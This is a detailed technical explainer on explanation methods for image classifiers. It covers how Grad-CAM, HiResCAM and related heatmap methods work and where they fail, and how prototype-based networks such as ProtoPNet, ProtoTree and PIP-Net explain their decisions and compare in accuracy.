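In a network that CAM can handle, Grad-CAM and CAM agree. The derivative of the logit with respect to each cell of feature map *k* is $w_k^c / Z$, so the average of these derivatives is also $w_k^c / Z$. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by *Z*, and rescaling the map for display removes this constant.

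Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It works for any output with a gradient, such as a word in an image caption.

### What the ReLU and the rescaling discard

In the four-cell example, the ReLU turns the cell scores 12, 0, −2 and −2 into 12, 0, 0 and 0. The two cells that count against "greyhound" now look the same as the empty one, and the average is 3 instead of the true logit of 2.

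Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative cells probably belong to other classes. Leaving out the ReLU raised their error in locating objects from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent. This supports using the ReLU to locate objects, but explaining a low score requires the negative cells. Reversing the sign of the gradients before applying the ReLU recovers these cells as a separate map, which highlights regions whose removal should raise the score.

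Rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 also hides how strong the evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell to less than one in a trillion, yet the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, but it also means that a class can have a clear, bright map even when the network gives it a very low probability.

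### Enlarging a coarse grid

For a 224 by 224 photograph, ResNet's 7 by 7 grid provides 49 numbers for 50,176 pixels. Bilinear interpolation is usually used to fill in the rest, giving each pixel a weighted average of the values at the four nearest cell centres. The centres are 32 pixels apart, so a single bright cell becomes a soft spot up to 64 pixels wide. With a 14 by 14 grid, as in VGG-16, the spot is up to 32 pixels wide. The smooth outline comes from the interpolation and does not show the shape of the evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles because the grid was coarse.

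Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, with a Guided Backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the result shows the animal's stripes and pointed ears, which Selvaraju and colleagues interpret as features that matter for this class. But Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same details for every class, so the stripes would probably appear for any other class whose Grad-CAM map covered the cat.

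### One weight for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM gives every cell of a feature map the same weight, although later layers may treat the cells differently. For example, a single feature map might have an activation of 1 at both the top and bottom of the image, while the next layer uses only the top, giving a score of 1. The gradient is then 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom, but Grad-CAM weights both by the average, 0.5.

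| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Grad-CAM highlights both halves equally, although the network ignores the bottom. It can also miss evidence. If the next layer subtracts the bottom activation from the top one, and the top is 2 and the bottom is 1, the score is again 1. But the gradients, 1 and −1, average to zero, so the map is blank.

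Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed to leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative:

$$H_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \, A_{ij}^k$$

HiResCAM is gradient times input, with the feature maps as the input instead of the pixels. If a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps, the derivatives are that layer's weights and the cell values add up to the logit apart from a constant, so HiResCAM is as exact as CAM.

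With more layers in between, the guarantee no longer holds, because the derivatives describe only the effect of small changes. If the score has saturated, the derivatives are zero, and both HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give a blank map.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on a ResNet and a DenseNet that they had altered to end in one fully connected layer without averaging. The Grad-CAM maps differed from the true contributions for every object class. HiResCAM's error was necessarily zero, because its formula defines the true contributions in such a network.

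In a survey, people judged the Grad-CAM maps to be larger and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging the gradients gives too much weight to certain feature maps. In one example they traced, those feature maps happened to cover more of the object. This error can therefore make Grad-CAM maps look more plausible, though less so on medical images. In examples from chest scans, Grad-CAM maps made it look as if a network had based its findings about the lungs on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

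### A network that cannot see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem on a network with a known blind spot. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16 and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the lower 9 of the final grid's 14 rows to the next layer. Cells in the upper five rows still respond to pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the image, cannot affect the output.

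The network still classified images well after training. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.0 per cent of the validation images, compared with 90.4 per cent for the same network without the blind spot.

A theorem covers a simpler network before training, with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the grid. All other weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If the network has *V* > 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position satisfies

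$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \ge \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \, \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert m \rVert_2$$

Here *h* × *w* and *h′* × *w′* are the sizes of the grid before and after pooling, and $\lVert m \rVert_2$ measures the pixel values in the patch beneath the position. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, and it is the same in the half the network ignores as in the half it uses.

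The theorem is weaker than it may sound, since a given random network highlights a given unseen position only about half the time. Before the ReLU, the value at each position is equally likely to be positive or negative, as the random weights are. The expected value is positive only because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 images to find out what happens after training. Each image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen band. STACK-MIX joins the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. STACK-GEN contains generated pictures of one animal stacked on top of another, which avoids the visible seam.

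The tests covered Grad-CAM and seven related methods, most of which differ only in how they weight each feature map. The last two columns show the map's size within the unseen band as a percentage of its size over the whole image, where "size" is the square root of the sum of squared values.

| Method | Weight of a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
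| Grad-CAM++ | Average of the positive gradients, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting strongly activated cells more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Score of the image when the feature map serves as a mask | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative drop in the score when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Whatever weights make the masked image score highest | 32.7 | 32.0 |
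| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate weight for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because these percentages are calculated with a square root, a uniform map would score 49, not 24, and a map that scores 22.7 has only about 5 per cent of its squared brightness in the band. Grad-CAM therefore does much better than a uniform map, but the correct value is zero.

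Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM have the same problem even though they use no gradients, so gradients are not the root cause. In the example with the top and bottom cells, setting the feature map to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0, so Ablation-CAM gives the whole map a weight of 1 and highlights both halves.

Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM errs in the other direction by leaving out pixels that can affect the network's output. Its map is zero in the lower nine rows of the grid, which leaves 61 per cent of the enlarged image blank, although only 24 per cent of the image cannot affect the output. The remaining 37 per cent can affect it through the receptive fields of the cells above. HiResCAM's values are correct for the cells, up to the limits of the gradient, but a cell does not correspond exactly to the pixels beneath it.

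### Networks the objection does not affect

The objection does not apply to the last feature maps of a network that averages each map and feeds the averages to a single linear layer. Draelos and Carin name ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a given map, so averaging it loses nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same result. Nobody could build the blind spot into these networks the same way, because they have no separate weights for the bottom of the grid.

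If the network that classified the greyhound photograph was of this type, the bright area over the book in its Grad-CAM map correctly marks the cells that raised the logit. Those cells may still have responded partly to the dog, because their receptive fields cover the whole image.

The objection does apply to VGG-16 and other networks that treat locations differently after the last convolution, and to earlier layers of a ResNet, where the gradient varies from cell to cell. It can apply even just before the last activation function. EfficientNet averages its final activations too, but Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave different maps when *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) used the values from before that function.

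### Choice of layer

Most people apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to progressively earlier layers of VGG-16, the maps located a cat less accurately, because early filters respond to local details that many classes share. In a 200-layer ResNet, the Grad-CAM maps changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the feature maps changed size.

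An earlier layer has a finer grid, which matters for small objects. After bilinear enlargement, the brightest point of a map always lies at the centre of a cell, so a small object that lies between two centres cannot contain it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, adding a finer layer if the object covers fewer than about four cells, which is 8 per cent of the image on a 7 by 7 grid.

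Pituitary tumours in the brain scans covered only 0.9 cells of the final grid, and Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 1.3 per cent of cases. Adding a 30 by 30 layer raised this share from 7 to 28 per cent for the paper's own method. For objects in everyday photographs, the benefit of the finer layer faded at roughly the predicted size.

The extra layer helped only when each cell had its own weight. With one weight per feature map, adding the layer slightly lowered the success rate on the brain scans, since averaging is most harmful in earlier layers. LayerCAM, an older method, also combines layers and uses the gradient at each location, but it keeps only the positive values.

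### Variants from 2025 and 2026

*SVD-Fusion CAM*, from November 2026, is a compromise between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. It arranges the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average, and HiResCAM keeps the whole table. SVD-Fusion CAM keeps only the strongest patterns in the table, which it finds with singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table as the sum of a few simpler ones.

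Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that this gives the best approximation of the gradients for a given number of patterns, and that Grad-CAM's approximation is never more accurate than the one-pattern version's. HiResCAM has no error by this measure. The strongest pattern contains only about a third of the gradient's energy (its sum of squares), yet the resulting maps fit the tumours better than HiResCAM's. The reason to discard the other patterns is therefore better localisation rather than greater faithfulness to the network.

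*Fusion-CAM* (2026) combines a gradient-based map with one made by masking the image. It takes the higher value where the two maps agree and a softened average where they disagree, so it treats agreement as a sign of reliability. But two such maps can share the same error. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both give each feature map a single weight, and both highlighted the unseen band in the blind-spot experiment.

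*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on such methods and concludes that no weighting rule yet combines faithfulness, high resolution, low computation and independence from the network's design. One method it describes, Finer-CAM, keeps the weighting rule but explains the difference between two logits, such as "greyhound" minus "whippet". In a network with an averaging step, this amounts to subtracting the whippet CAM map from the greyhound map before the ReLU, so features that both breeds share cancel out. The resulting map depends on the choice of the second class, and Eshghi and colleagues note that the method works best when the two classes look very similar.

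### Vision transformers

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that CAM also applies directly to transformers that average their patch tokens before a linear layer. Each token replaces a cell of the feature map, and the token scores again average to the logit. These scores are exact for the tokens, but self-attention has already mixed information between the tokens.

The standard vision transformer computes its logits from the class token alone. After the last layer, the patch tokens no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero and an ordinary Grad-CAM map is blank. One solution is to take the weights from the class token's gradient and apply them to the patch tokens. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) similarly applies the classifier's weights to the patch tokens. Such a map shows how each patch would score if it replaced the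 class token, rather than what it contributed to the actual score.

Using an earlier layer gives non-zero gradients but leaves many choices about how to compute the map. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each layer to take the "feature maps" from, including the normalized tokens and the attention weights, and two ways to average the gradients. For ViT-B/16, a standard transformer, this gives well over 100 possible maps of the same image. When these were computed for a picture of a terrier, some highlighted the dog, others highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost like negatives of the dog. *TextCAM* (2025), a method that adds verbal descriptions to the maps, also reports that Grad-CAM's weights can be less stable on some transformers.

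Wall and colleagues then examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on transformers. Of these, 58 per cent cited only versions of the method designed for convolutional networks, and only 15 per cent justified the adaptation to transformers or cited earlier work that had made it. The sample came from a few computer vision and machine learning venues, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

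Readers can reproduce a transformer's Grad-CAM heatmap only if the paper names the layer, the features, the source of the gradients and how they were combined. Wall and colleagues found that middle layers often gave more convincing pictures than the last one, so researchers who choose a layer by eye may select for plausibility without noticing. Readers need the same details to check for this.

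## ProtoPNet and similarity to training patches

A Grad-CAM map marks the cells that raise a class score, but does not show which examples of the class they resemble. ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network, pairs each heatmap with a patch from a training photograph, so a user can see, for example, that the head of the bird in the input image resembles the head of a bird in the training set. ProtoPNet uses this comparison to classify the image, so it cannot explain an existing ResNet. One has to train a ProtoPNet instead, which is a different classifier with its own error rate.

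Chen and colleagues designed ProtoPNet for classes that differ only in small details, and tested it on 200 bird species and 196 car models.

### From grid cells to class scores

ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary network, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two further layers recombine the feature maps within each cell. The result is a 7 by 7 grid in which every cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1. The network also stores ten prototypes for each class, 2,000 in all for the birds, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as a cell's. The classification then takes four steps:

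1. Compute the squared distance $d^2$ between each prototype and each of the 49 cells.
2. Convert each distance into a similarity, which is large when the distance is small.
3. For each prototype, keep only the largest similarity among the 49 cells.
4. For each class, multiply these 2,000 similarities by the weights for that class and add them up to get the logit.

If *z* stands for a cell's vector, $p_j$ for a prototype and $w_{cj}$ for the weight between prototype *j* and class *c*, the formulas are

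$$g_j = \max_{z} \, \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad S_c = \sum_j w_{cj} \, g_j$$

The small number ε prevents division by zero and caps the similarity. With ε = 0.0001, a cell identical to the prototype has a similarity of log 10,000, or about 9.2. The similarity drops to 2.4 at a squared distance of 0.1 and to 0.69 at a squared distance of 1, so near-perfect matches count for much more than fair ones.

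In one example, the network classifies a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. One prototype of that species, taken from a head, matches the bird's head with a similarity of 6.499, and another, taken from a wing, matches its wing with a similarity of 4.392. With the same ε, these similarities correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. If both weights were 1, the two matches would add 10.891 to the woodpecker's logit. The species' other prototypes also add to this logit, and the network makes the same comparisons for every other species. Prototypes of the wrong species can match too, but usually less well. For a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.954 to a head of its own species and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

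Each prototype's heatmap is the grid of 49 similarities from step 2, enlarged to the size of the photograph. Chen and colleagues also draw a box around the brightest 5 per cent of the pixels. Only the brightest cell affects the score, whereas in class activation mapping every cell does. If one prototype matched both of the greyhound's ears equally well, covering one ear would remove a bright spot from the map but leave the logit unchanged.

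### Three stages of training

In the first stage, training adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The weights of the last layer stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. For *n* training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the quantity to minimize is

$$\text{classification error} + \lambda_1 \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 \; - \; \lambda_2 \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

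where $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the image's own class, and *z* runs over the cells of image *i*. The second term, the cluster cost, is small if every training image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its class. The third, the separation cost, rewards a large distance between the image and the nearest prototype of any other class. A patch of sky should therefore make a poor prototype, since photographs of other species would match it as well. Some background prototypes survive anyway. Chen and colleagues recognise them by the mixture of species among their closest training patches, and can remove them automatically.

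After this stage, the prototypes are vectors that don't yet correspond to any particular picture. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the closest cell vector from any training image of its class. Each prototype is then exactly the network's representation of a real patch, so the user can look at that patch. An earlier prototype network used a decoder, an extra network that turns vectors back into pictures, but the decoder failed to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs.

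The third stage retrains only the last layer's weights. It penalizes the absolute size of the weights between prototypes and other classes, which pushes them from −0.5 towards zero. The network's classifications then depend less on reasoning of the form "it is this species because it does not look like that one". The three stages can be repeated.

### What the projection theorem guarantees

Projection changes the vectors the network calculates with, so it could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on this effect for any image that the network classified correctly beforehand. The theorem has these conditions:

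- The patch of the image that was closest to a prototype before projection is still the closest one afterwards.
- No prototype moves far compared with its distance from that patch. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the allowance. With δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct class may move by 22 per cent of the distance, which itself must not exceed 0.71. A prototype of another class may move by slightly less than 18 per cent.
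- Every class has the same number of prototypes, $m'$.
- The weights are exactly 1 between a prototype and its own class, and exactly 0 otherwise.

Under these conditions, the logit of the correct class falls by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big( (1 + \delta)(2 - \delta) \big)$$

and the logit of any other class rises by at most the same amount. The prediction therefore stays the same if the correct class leads by at least $2\Delta_{\max}$.

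This guarantee is weak. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class, $\Delta_{\max}$ is at least 10 × log 2, or 6.9, and the required lead is at least 13.9. With a lead of 13.9, the network gives the correct class about a million times the probability of the next most likely class. The bound stays above 6.9 even if the prototypes hardly move. The last condition also fails at the first projection, because the weights to other classes are then −0.5. Whether projection is harmless in practice therefore has to be measured.

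### Accuracy of the original network

The table gives the share of birds that each network classified correctly, with and without the prototype layer. The photographs were cropped to the bird.

| Convolutional layers | ProtoPNet | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
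| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

Prototypes improved the accuracy of the two VGG networks and reduced that of the others by up to 3.5 percentage points. Adding up the logits of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8 per cent but tripled the number of prototypes to 6,000. On uncropped photographs, the three networks that Chen and colleagues tested were 4 to 6 points less accurate, and together they reached 80.8 per cent.

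### Which part of the calculation is visible

The main claim for ProtoPNet is that its explanation is the calculation itself. Anyone who has the 49 cell vectors, the prototypes and the weights can recompute the logit exactly. Class activation mapping is equally exact for the last step of a ResNet, but ProtoPNet also uses training patches in its calculation, so replacing a prototype with another patch changes the scores. One could look up which training patches activate a ResNet's filters most strongly and call them prototypes, but, as Chen and colleagues point out, the network would not use them in its calculation.

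The claim covers only the last steps, because the layers that turn pixels into cell vectors are as opaque as in any other network. A squared distance of 0.0014 means that two vectors are close, but not whether they match because of the colour of the heads, their shape or the foliage behind them. The enlarged map may also show the match in the wrong place, since the receptive fields are so large.

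Although ProtoPNet's calculation is open to inspection, a user would have to check 2,000 similarities to follow a single bird prediction in full. Much of the later work tries to reduce that number.

### A tree of prototypes

In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) arranged the prototypes in a binary tree, called ProtoTree, with one prototype at each branching point. If the closest cell lies at distance *d* from the prototype, the image goes right with weight $e^{-d}$ and left with the remaining weight. At a distance of 0.1, for example, about 90 per cent of the weight goes right and 10 per cent goes left. Each leaf contains a set of class probabilities. The prediction is the average of these probabilities over all leaves, with each leaf weighted by the product of the weights along the path to it.

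After training, the network can follow only the most probable path. This gave the same answer as the full average for 99.9 per cent of the test images and required at most nine comparisons per bird. Going left means a feature is absent, so the tree uses the negative evidence that ProtoPNet's third stage suppresses. It can identify a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. One branch separated grey catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs were usually surrounded by sky or water. Users can find such shortcuts by reading the tree.

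A tree nine levels deep starts with 511 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues removed the branches whose leaves favoured no class, which left about 202 prototypes, roughly one per species. They projected the prototypes onto real patches only once, at the end. The prototypes were already so close to those patches (0.002 away on average) that accuracy stayed at 82.2 per cent. For this model at least, that result is much stronger evidence than the theorem that projection preserves accuracy.

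The gain over ProtoPNet's 79.2 per cent is harder to interpret because ProtoTree used a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on photographs of plants and animals, while the ProtoPNet in the comparison used a 34-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. ProtoTree also does poorly on some other datasets. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) lists its accuracy as 58.9 per cent on dog breeds and 17.5 per cent on flowers, compared with 85.3 and 95.6 per cent for a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny.

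### A shared pool

ProtoPool, from *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021), keeps ProtoPNet's weighted sum but lets several classes use the same prototype. Each class has a few slots, and each slot holds a probability distribution over the whole pool. As *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) explains, a slot's value is the average similarity under its distribution:

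$$g_{\text{slot}} = \sum_i q_i \, g_i$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of prototype *i*. Training adds random noise to the distributions at the start, so that the slots try out different prototypes before they settle.

ProtoPool also changes the similarity score from the maximum over the cells to the maximum minus the average. A prototype that matches every cell with a similarity of 3, as a patch of plain sky might, then scores 0, while one that matches a single cell with 3 and the other 48 with 0 scores 2.94. This favours prototypes for small, distinctive parts. ProtoPool reached 85.5 per cent accuracy on the birds with 202 prototypes. *ProtoMask* (2025) notes that shared prototypes can represent more general characteristics but may also become more complex.

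### PIP-Net

A prototype can be useful to the classifier and still make no sense to a person. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) point out in *PIP-Net* that if the class "happy" contains pictures with either a sun or a dog, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree could learn a single prototype for both, because training pulls the images of a class towards the same prototypes whether or not they look alike.

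PIP-Net therefore learns what counts as similar before it learns the classes. It makes two randomly altered versions of each training photograph that a person would still consider similar, and trains the network to assign the same prototype to corresponding patches. A second training term requires every prototype to occur at least once in each batch of images, because otherwise the network could satisfy the first requirement by assigning all patches to one prototype.

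Each of the model's final feature maps is itself a prototype, so there are no stored vectors to measure distances from. A softmax across the feature maps gives every cell values that add up to 1, ideally with a 1 for one prototype and 0 for the rest. A prototype's largest value over all the cells indicates how strongly it is present, and the class score is a weighted sum of these largest values. Since no weight is negative and most are zero, the result resembles a scoring sheet. Nauta and colleagues removed some of the downsampling in the convolutional layers, which makes the grid 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 instead of 7 by 7.

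With ConvNeXt-Tiny, PIP-Net classified 84.3 per cent of the birds correctly. It used 495 prototypes in total, but only about ten per photograph, four of them for the predicted class. If no prototype is present, all scores stay near zero, and the model can return no class. In one test, a PIP-Net trained on cats and dogs, with a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of pet photographs, also accepted 0.9 per cent of car photographs and 12.9 per cent of bird photographs. PIP-Net registers whether a part is present but not how often, so it is unsuitable for classes that differ only in the number of parts.

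PIP-Net does not use projection. It displays the training patches that most strongly activate each feature map, but does not use them to classify an image. This is close to the practice that Chen and colleagues criticised in ordinary networks, although PIP-Net's training encourages each feature map to respond to one kind of patch.

Because prototypes are part of the model, users can correct them. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for splitting PIP-Net prototypes that mix two things, such as throats and heads. The user sorts some of the prototype's patches into two groups. The tool then copies the prototype, trains each copy on one group without changing the other prototypes, and readjusts the weights of the two copies.

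### Transformer backbones

ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT replace the convolutional backbone, the network that supplies the cell vectors, with a vision transformer and compare prototypes with its patch tokens. These tokens already mix information from the whole image, so locating a match in the image remains a problem.

In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) used DINOv2, a transformer trained on photographs without labels. They sorted the tokens of each bird species into five groups of roughly equal size and used the average of each group as a prototype. The equal sizes are meant to prevent several prototypes from describing the same part. They then kept the prototypes fixed and trained an extra transformer block to bring the tokens closer to them. This last step raised accuracy from 78.0 per cent to about 91 per cent.

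Most of this improvement on the original 79.2 per cent probably comes from the backbone. When Zhu and colleagues trained the original ProtoPNet on the same transformer, also with five prototypes per class, it reached 88.2 per cent. Their main comparison includes no plain classifier, so it doesn't show how much using prototypes lowers accuracy.

Other recent models change what a prototype is. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) uses sets of token vectors from the image model DINOv3, so that one prototype can cover an irregular shape such as a curved horn. OPAL reserves five feature maps for each class in advance, instead of learning prototypes, and trains the backbone to activate them at distinct places in the image. This requires only one stage of training and no projection, but the prototypes are directions in feature space chosen beforehand,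 and training patches only illustrate them.

### Prototypes for frozen networks

For years, prototype models were largely limited to datasets of birds, cars and similar subjects. PIP-Net, an early exception, reached 85 per cent accuracy on 158 ImageNet classes, compared with 91 per cent for a plain ConvNeXt. *AtomEx* (2026) reports that no trained ImageNet versions of ProtoPNet, PIP-Net, ProtoViT or ProtoPFormer were publicly available. Comparing them with a heatmap method on ImageNet would require training new models, and the two methods would then be explaining different classifiers.

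One way to reach a larger scale is to keep the backbone frozen (unchanged). *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) first builds a "codebook" of prototypes, usually ten times as many as there are classes. It assigns each cell vector to the prototype that points in the most similar direction, and moves that prototype towards the vectors assigned to it. It then replaces the network's last layer with a scoring sheet like PIP-Net's. This training places each prototype near the centre of a group of patches, so a prototype need not equal any single patch.

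Even with a frozen backbone, replacing the last layer changes some predictions. Carretero and colleagues describe two methods that avoid this by rewriting the existing last layer. One of them splits its weights into parts. The other, EPIC, recombines the final feature maps with an invertible transformation. If *a* is the vector of averaged feature maps, *W* the matrix of class weights and *U* an invertible matrix, then

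$$W a = (W U^{-1})(U a)$$

The logits are identical, but the new features $Ua$ may be easier to illustrate with training patches. Carretero and colleagues note that these prototypes are a post-hoc explanation and that the features the model has already learned limit the prototypes' quality. EPIC needs a network that averages its feature maps before a single linear layer, so it does not work on transformers that classify from a class token, according to *AtomEx*.

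### The accuracy gap in 2026

The fairest way to measure how much using prototypes reduces performance is to compare a prototype model with a plain classifier on the same backbone. The figures below, except those in the first row, come from Janusz and colleagues. DeiT-Small, like ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer.

| Images | Backbone | Plain classifier | Prototype model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-34 | 82.3 | ProtoPNet 79.2 |
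| Birds | ResNet-50 | 84.5 | ProtoPool 85.5, ProtoQuant 82.5 |
| Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4 | PIP-Net 84.3, ProtoQuant 87.6 |
| Birds | DeiT-Small | 86.9 | ProtoViT 85.4, ProtoQuant 86.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.9 | ProtoQuant 77.9 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1 | ProtoQuant 82.9 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 80.7 | ProtoQuant 80.1 |

With ResNet-50 on the bird images, ProtoPool scores one point higher than the plain classifier. In the other rows, the best prototype model matches the plain classifier or scores up to about 3 points lower, and ProtoQuant comes closest on the transformers. InfoDisent, an earlier method for frozen backbones, lost 13 points with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so the improvement at that scale is recent.

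Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL matched or beat the plain classifier in 39 of 45 comparisons, but this result depends on how well the plain classifiers were trained. On the bird images, OPAL raised ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy from 84.2 to 85.6 per cent, but Janusz and colleagues report 88.4 per cent for the plain network. OPAL also raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.6 to 80.8 per cent, but Janusz and colleagues report 84.5 per cent without it. OPAL may make a short training run more effective, but these numbers do not show that prototypes improve on a well-trained network.

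ProtoQuant also comes closest to the plain network's accuracy when its explanations can use many prototypes. With ConvNeXt-Tiny on the bird images, it reached 87.8 per cent when each class could use the whole codebook. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most heavily weighted prototypes per class, accuracy fell to 67.2 per cent. Further training raised it to 86.1 per cent, about 2 points below the plain network.

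## How far a prototype's heatmap can be trusted

When ProtoPNet recognises a woodpecker, it displays a box around the bird's head beside a stored patch of another woodpecker's head. The calculation guarantees only that one of the 49 cell vectors lies close to a stored vector. A viewer will probably also conclude that the network found the match at the head, that the heads matched because they look alike, and that the prototype stands for woodpecker heads in general, but the calculation doesn't guarantee any of these.

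### Location of the match

ProtoPNet enlarges the similarity grid and draws a box around the brightest 5 per cent of it. That is about 2,500 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, whether the match depended on an eye or on the whole bird. ProtoTree sets every cell except the best match to zero, then enlarges the grid. Neither method takes the receptive field into account. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) points out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses the result.

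In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) trained a ProtoPNet on a set of photographs in which some of the horse pictures had a watermark. The heatmap of one horse prototype highlighted the lower left corner of its training image, which contained both grass and the watermark, so a user could not tell which of the two the network had learned.

Their remedy, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), applies layer-wise relevance propagation to a single prototype. It starts from the prototype's similarity score instead of a class logit, and uses a special rule for the layer that computes the similarities, then the usual rules down to the pixels. The PRP map for the horse prototype highlighted the letters of the watermark. On a test photograph, ProtoPNet's own map spread over almost the whole picture, while the PRP map again highlighted the text.

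Gautam and colleagues found that most of the network's prototypes had picked up something of the watermark artefact, so deleting a single prototype would not fix the network. They propose instead to group the training images by their PRP maps and remove the images that contain the artefact.

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the maps by deletion. They blackened each map's highest-rated pixels in small steps, up to 2 per cent of the image, and measured how much of the similarity remained at the cell where the match had occurred. The table gives the average share that remained for patches of test photographs, using a 50-layer ResNet. A lower number means the map found pixels the match depended on.

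| Model and images | Enlarged grid | SmoothGrad times input | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, uncropped birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged grid did little better than choosing pixels at random. However, the test favours finer maps, because the 2 per cent of the image it allows is about the area of one grid cell. The pixels selected with the enlarged grid therefore fall in one compact spot, while those selected with PRP can be the most important ones from a wider area. In one example from a longer version of the paper, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), deleting pixels according to the enlarged grid had almost no effect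 on the similarity. Deleting 1 per cent of the image according to SmoothGrad reduced the similarity to 2 per cent of its original value, and PRP achieved the same reduction with half as many pixels.

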